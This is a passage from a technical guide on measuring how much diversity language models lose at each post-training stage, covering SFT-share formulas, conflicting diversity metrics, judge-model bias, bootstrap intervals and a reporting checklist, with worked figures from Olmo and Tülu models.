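If a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2, their effective diversity score is 0.128. If the SFT checkpoint's stories have a quality of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.5, their score is 0.245, nearly double the base model's, even though the stories are more alike.

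The table gives the effect size of each change, measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the later model scored higher.

| Task | Comparison | Diversity without regard to quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Base to SFT | −0.42 (not significant) | +1.36 |
| Programs | SFT to DPO | −1.52 | +0.39 (not significant) |
| Programs | SFT to RL | −2.29 | +2.49 |
| Stories | Base to SFT | −2.61 | +1.66 |
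| Stories | SFT to DPO | −1.61 | +0.96 |
| Stories | SFT to RL | −4.67 | +2.76 |

For stories, SFT greatly reduced ordinary diversity but greatly increased effective diversity, so a developer who wants many usable stories would prefer the SFT checkpoint to the base model. A researcher needs the two factors separately to tell whether the good stories became more alike, because their product can increase even if they did, as long as quality rises enough.

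Shypula and colleagues had each model write functions for 108 loosely described tasks. They counted a program as valid if it ran on all the test inputs and returned something, and two valid programs as different if their outputs differed. Running the programs is more objective than relying on a judge's opinion, but it doesn't test correctness, because these tasks have no correct answer.

The pairwise formula also counts a working program and a crashing one as different, so errors can still raise the diversity score. If all 16 programs work identically, the score is 0, but if 8 of them crash, 64 of the 120 pairs count as different and the score is 0.53. The study's other definition avoids this problem. It divides the number of distinct working behaviours by the number of attempts, which gives 1/16 in both cases.

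When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. They didn't compare base and SFT models this way. Their results show that SFT gives more usable variety per attempt than base models, but not whether the valid programs became more or less varied.

### Judging quality with a model

Both studies rely on a language model where no program can check the answers. Shypula and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini to rate both the quality of stories and their similarity, so a bias in that model can affect both parts of the score. Quality counts twice in the formula, so if the judge rates polished, conventional prose 0.8 and equally good but rougher prose 0.6, the conventional stories score 78% higher at the same similarity.

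Such a bias would matter most when comparing a base model with an SFT checkpoint, since SFT teaches the assistant style that a judge is likely to favour. Filtering would then remove unusual but good answers along with the bad ones, and the analysis would count this lost variety as lost errors. Karouzos and colleagues used the same judge for eight Olmo 3 tasks, and GPT-4.1 wrote some of the Instruct training data, so the judge may favour that style. They treat the judge's results as supplementary evidence. Shypula and colleagues chose programming tasks partly because few researchers had tested how reliably language models judge diversity.

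Human raters should check a sample of the answers that the judge model rejects, especially those from the base model, without knowing which model wrote them. Repeating the analysis with a judge from another model family and at several quality thresholds would show whether the conclusion depends on either choice. On contested questions, even human raters may disagree about which answers are good, and a quality filter could remove the minority views whose loss the study is meant to detect.

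## Working out how much of the loss belongs to the supervised stage

Once a researcher has diversity scores for the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the final model, the SFT share takes one line of arithmetic:

SFT share = (base score − SFT score) / (base score − final score).

In the running example, the number of distinct answers falls from 6 in the base model to 3 after SFT and 2 after reward training, so SFT accounts for 3/4, or 75%, of the loss. The SFT share is 63% when measured by entropy and 79% when measured by the effective number of answers, 1/C.

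Correcting C for the small sample widens the range. The corrected effective number falls from 6.4 in the base model to 2.05 after SFT and 1.25 after reward training, so SFT accounts for 85% of the loss. Mean pairwise distance, which depends on the same matching pairs of answers, gives 52%. The effective number assigns more of the loss to SFT because taking the inverse of C stretches the gap between varied models and shrinks the gap between repetitive ones. An SFT share is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the metric.

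### Metrics that move in opposite directions

Every metric falls at both stages in the running example, but not in Olmo 3. The table shows averages of the per-task scores that Karouzos and colleagues published. The averages for SBERT distance and EAD cover 15 tasks, and those for NLI diversity cover the 12 tasks other than code.

| Metric | Lineage | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
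| SBERT distance | Think | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| SBERT distance | Instruct | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| EAD | Think | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| EAD | Instruct | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| NLI diversity | Think | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| NLI diversity | Instruct | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In Olmo 3 Think, SFT and DPO made the wording more varied and the meaning less varied, and RL did the reverse. Someone who measured only EAD, the lexical score, would conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes the model more diverse.

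The two metrics conflict most clearly on stories. On WritingPrompts, Think's SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.24 at SFT and ended at 0.20, while its EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.73 and ended at 0.80. The SFT share is 88% on both metrics even though they moved in opposite directions, so a share should be reported with the direction of the change.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same content. Part of the rise in EAD may instead come from the base model repeating itself. A model that repeats the same paragraph within each story scores low on EAD, even if its 16 stories have different subjects. The low sampling temperature may have encouraged this repetition. When the researchers checked at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7, the base model's EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while its SBERT distance rose only from 0.54 to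 0.59. Even 0.36 is less than half the final model's score, so the settings probably don't explain the whole rise.

EAD also does not always rise. The final Think model had lower EAD than the base model on XSum, GSM8K, MATH-Algebra, HumanEval and MBPP. In the OPT experiments by Kirk and colleagues, EAD and SBERT distance both fell steeply during RLHF.

NLI diversity can differ between models that have nearly the same SBERT distance. On PRISM, the contested-topics task, the final Think and Instruct models have SBERT distances of 0.091 and 0.090, but their NLI scores are 1.04 and 0.95, compared with 1.09 for the base model. On stories, both models have an SBERT distance of about 0.20, and their NLI scores are 1.12 and 1.02. Think has the higher NLI score on nine of the 12 tasks, and Instruct is ahead by 0.03 on each of the three mathematics tasks.

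On PRISM, the gap in NLI diversity was already present at the SFT checkpoints, where Think scored 1.04 and Instruct 0.93. Karouzos and colleagues read Instruct's score as a sign that its answers converged in stance as well as form. This is uncertain for long answers because of how the score was computed. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so the researchers compared the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. Answers to PRISM average about 720 words across their models, and two answers that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated, which would raise the score.

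The metrics also disagree on code, even among correct answers. On MBPP, the SFT share of the loss for Instruct is 81% by SBERT distance over all answers and 71% over correct answers only. For correct answers, UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, gives 68%, while syntax-tree distance gives 104%. The syntax-tree share exceeds 100% because the distance fell from 0.93 to 0.68 at SFT, rose to 0.78 at DPO and ended at 0.69. According to the embeddings, by contrast, DPO made the correct programs more alike.

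All these metrics can also miss the same loss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that in creative writing, stories' emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even when the model was trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge those techniques by lexical and embedding metrics, which the paper considers superficial. For example, ten stories about different subjects could all move from hardship to hope and still have a high average embedding distance.

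The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies implicit signals in the preference data. If so, an embedding-based estimate of SFT's share of the loss could be too high for stories, because it would leave out some of the narrowing that preference training causes. The paper does not divide the loss between SFT and later stages, so the size of any such error is unknown.

### SFT shares from published scores

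The table below applies the formula to three studies. The shares are calculated from published averages, and the studies do not report them. The Olmo 3 rows, from Karouzos and colleagues, use the average percentage of the base model's SBERT distance that remains. The OLMo 2 rows use the in-context metric of Khoriaty and colleagues. The last three rows use the answer entropy that Parikh measured with one-word prompts.

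| Model | Prompts | Metric | Base | SFT | Final | SFT share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 15 tasks | SBERT, % of base | 100 | 38 | 38 | 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15 tasks | SBERT, % of base | 100 | 62 | 34 | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | AlpacaEval | In-context | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.281 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | NoveltyBench | In-context | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.303 | 63% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | One-word | Entropy (bits) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.09 | 88% |
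| Olmo 3 7B | One-word | Entropy (bits) | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 73% |
| Tülu 3 8B | One-word | Entropy (bits) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 108% |

The supervised stage's share of the loss is above half in every case, which supports the view that much of the measured loss happens before any preference or reward training. The exact figures need more careful interpretation.

The supervised stage's share of the loss can be 100% even when later stages had an effect. In Think, DPO's loss of 4 points and RL's gain of 4 cancelled out. Tülu 3's share exceeds 100% because SFT removed 0.99 bits of diversity and the later stages restored 0.07. When diversity falls at one stage and rises at another, the changes at each stage are easier to understand than the percentage.

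The 58% for Instruct is the net result of its two supervised runs, so it doesn't describe the effect of the Instruct data alone.

### Points lost and proportions lost

The share measures every loss against the base model's score, which makes the first stage's loss look larger because that stage starts with the most diversity. In Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 23 percentage points. But those 23 points were 37% of the 62 left after SFT, so the two stages removed almost the same proportion of the diversity each received.

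Both descriptions are correct. Points show how much of the base model's variety each stage removed, while proportions show how strongly a stage narrowed the model it started from. Proportions are more useful for guessing how the same stage would affect another model, but the guess is still risky, since DPO removed only 4 points from Think, or about 11% of what remained.

Proportions multiply, so they can't simply be added into a total. For Instruct, 0.62 × 0.63 × 0.87 gives the final 34%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and allow a proportional share:

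proportional SFT share = ln(base score / SFT score) / ln(base score / final score).

For Instruct, this attributes 44% of the diversity loss to SFT, 43% to DPO and 13% to RL, compared with 58%, 35% and 8% when the calculation uses points. For OLMo 2, the same change of method lowers the SFT share from 76% to 71% on AlpacaEval and from 63% to 57% on NoveltyBench.

Entropy is the logarithm of the effective number of answers, so equal drops in entropy mean equal proportional drops in that number. In Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT accounts for 88% of the loss when measured by entropy. It accounts for 94% when measured by the effective number of answers, which falls from 9.1 in the base model to 2.5 after SFT and 2.1 after reward training. The entropy and SBERT rows in the table above therefore apply the same formula on different scales.

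### Why the shares can't be averaged

The seven shares in the table average 81%, but that average is not an estimate for any model or population of models. Four of the rows come from Olmo 3 releases and two from the same OLMo 2 checkpoints. OLMo 2's SFT data came from the Tülu 3 mixture, so even the different families are related. Testing one model on another set of prompts would change the average without adding evidence about other models.

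The rows also measure different things. One-word prompts test a single choice, while the 15 Olmo 3 tasks range from stories to programs. The in-context metric has a ceiling that could hide part of the loss at SFT and make SFT's share too low.

Differences in the base model's score matter more than they may seem to, because that score appears in both parts of the fraction. Another way to write the formula shows this:

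SFT share = 1 − (SFT score − final score) / (base score − final score).

If the later stages reduced diversity, any error that inflates the base score also raises the share of the loss attributed to SFT. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the average SBERT distance is 0.323 for the base model, 0.190 after SFT and 0.107 at the end, so SFT accounts for 62% of the loss. If off-topic continuations made up a fifth of the base model's score, removing them would lower it to 0.258 and the SFT share to 45%, while the losses at DPO and RL would stay the same. Studies that prompt their base models differently can therefore report different shares for models that narrowed by the same amount.

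Even within one study, the percentage depends on the method of averaging. The 62% is calculated from average distances, while the 58% in the table is the average of each task's percentage loss. The first method gives more weight to tasks with high distances, such as story writing, and the second weights all tasks equally.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. The SFT share for Instruct is 11% on TruthfulQA, 12% on CRUXEval, 84% on PRISM and 95% on WildBench. A researcher would therefore attribute most of the loss to DPO or to SFT depending on which of these tasks they tested.

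A single study can compare model families if it uses the same prompts, settings and metric for all of them. It should report the supervised stage's share of the loss separately for each family. Before combining the results, the researcher would also need to decide which families count as independent.

### Attaching uncertainty

Checkpoints in a lineage should answer the same prompts, so their scores form pairs. Some prompts invite more variety than others, and comparing two checkpoints on each prompt removes that variation from the test. Khoriaty and colleagues did this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They also published an effect size, d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences. A reader can use it to recover an approximate confidence interval:

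standard error = average difference / (d × √number of prompts).

On AlpacaEval, the score fell by an average of 0.151 at SFT (d = 1.615, 150 prompts), with a standard error of 0.0076 and a 95% interval of about 0.136 to 0.166. On NoveltyBench, it fell by 0.112 (d = 1.212, only 39 prompts), with an interval of about 0.082 to 0.142. The AlpacaEval p-value, 3.4 × 10⁻²⁴, is strong evidence that the score fell at SFT, but it doesn't measure how much of the total fall occurred there.

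The share itself needs its own interval. The simplest method is a bootstrap over prompts:

1. Put each prompt in a row, with its diversity score for every checkpoint.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until the new table has as many rows as the original. Keep each row whole so that the pairing survives.
3. Average each column and calculate the SFT share from the averages.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares.

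The researcher should average the scores across prompts before calculating the share, because a single prompt's share can be meaningless when its total change is small. If a prompt scores 0.300 for the base model, 0.290 after SFT and 0.295 at the end, the SFT share is 200%. A whole task can have the same problem. Think's NLI diversity on stories was 1.16 for the base model, 1.13 after SFT and 1.12 at the end, a share of 75%. Raising or lowering the SFT score by 0.01 would change the share to 50% or 100%, respectively.

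Resampling should also be done over prompts, not over the answers to each prompt. Drawing answers with replacement puts copies of the same answer in a set, which lowers its measured diversity. This lowers the measurement most for the most varied model, so it would make the loss at SFT look too small.

Parikh bootstrapped 90% intervals for the main scores of the 105 models by resampling the 96 categories 2,000 times. The table of training stages has no intervals, but a researcher could try to add them because the study's code and transcripts are public.

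Testing each stage separately doesn't show which one removed more. If the fall at SFT is significant and the fall at DPO is not, the two falls may still not differ significantly from each other. A direct test calculates this quantity for each prompt:

(base − SFT) − (SFT − DPO) = base − 2 × SFT + DPO.

An average clearly above zero means that SFT removed more points than DPO did.

The same calculation can use tasks instead of prompts. Karouzos and colleagues report the loss at each stage for every task, but without intervals. In the Instruct line, the SFT loss minus the DPO loss ranges from −54 points on CRUXEval to +69 on HumanEval, with a mean of +14 and a standard deviation of 44. With 15 tasks, an approximate 95% interval for the mean runs from −10 to +38 points. The differences vary too much to establish that SFT would remove more diversity than DPO on a new selection of tasks. In the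 Think line, SFT removed far more than DPO on all 15 tasks.

The interval treats the 15 tasks as a random sample of possible tasks, but the researchers chose them to cover particular skills. It still reflects the uncertainty more realistically than an interval from pooling about 7,500 prompts, which would be very narrow and ignore the variation between tasks.

Intervals of this kind do not account for variation between training runs. Each study measured one checkpoint per stage, and another run with the same data could have produced a somewhat more or less varied model. The intervals also do not cover systematic errors, such as a base model that ignores the prompt. The 20% adjustment above moved the Instruct share by 17 points, much more than the sampling error expected from a few hundred prompts in a result like OLMo 2's.

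### Checklist for a report on the SFT share

- **Checkpoints.** Name the exact weights and list every training run between them. Say whether the SFT figure covers more than one supervised run.
- **Prompts and sampling.** Give the number of prompts and answers, the temperature, top-p, length limit and prompt format for each checkpoint. Report how many of the base model's outputs answered the prompt.
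- **Scores.** Publish the average for every checkpoint in the metric's own units before converting anything to percentages.
- **Metrics.** Use at least one metric for wording and one for content. If they disagree, report both and read a sample of the answers. For stories, check openings and plots as well.
- **Correct answers.** Where a program can check the answers, repeat the calculation for correct answers only.
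- **Direction.** Give the change at each stage with its sign. Point out any stage that increased diversity.
- **Scale.** State each loss in points of the base score and as a percentage of the previous checkpoint's score.
- **Share.** Report it only if the total fall is clearly larger than its uncertainty, and say how you averaged over prompts and tasks.
- **Uncertainty.** Give a paired interval for each change and for the share. Say whether you resampled prompts or tasks, and how many training runs you measured.
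- **Comparison of stages.** Test the difference between two stages directly before claiming that one removed more.
- **Sensitivity.** Recalculate the share after removing the base model's off-topic outputs.
- **Data.** Publish the generated answers and the scores for each prompt, so that others can apply a different metric or scale.
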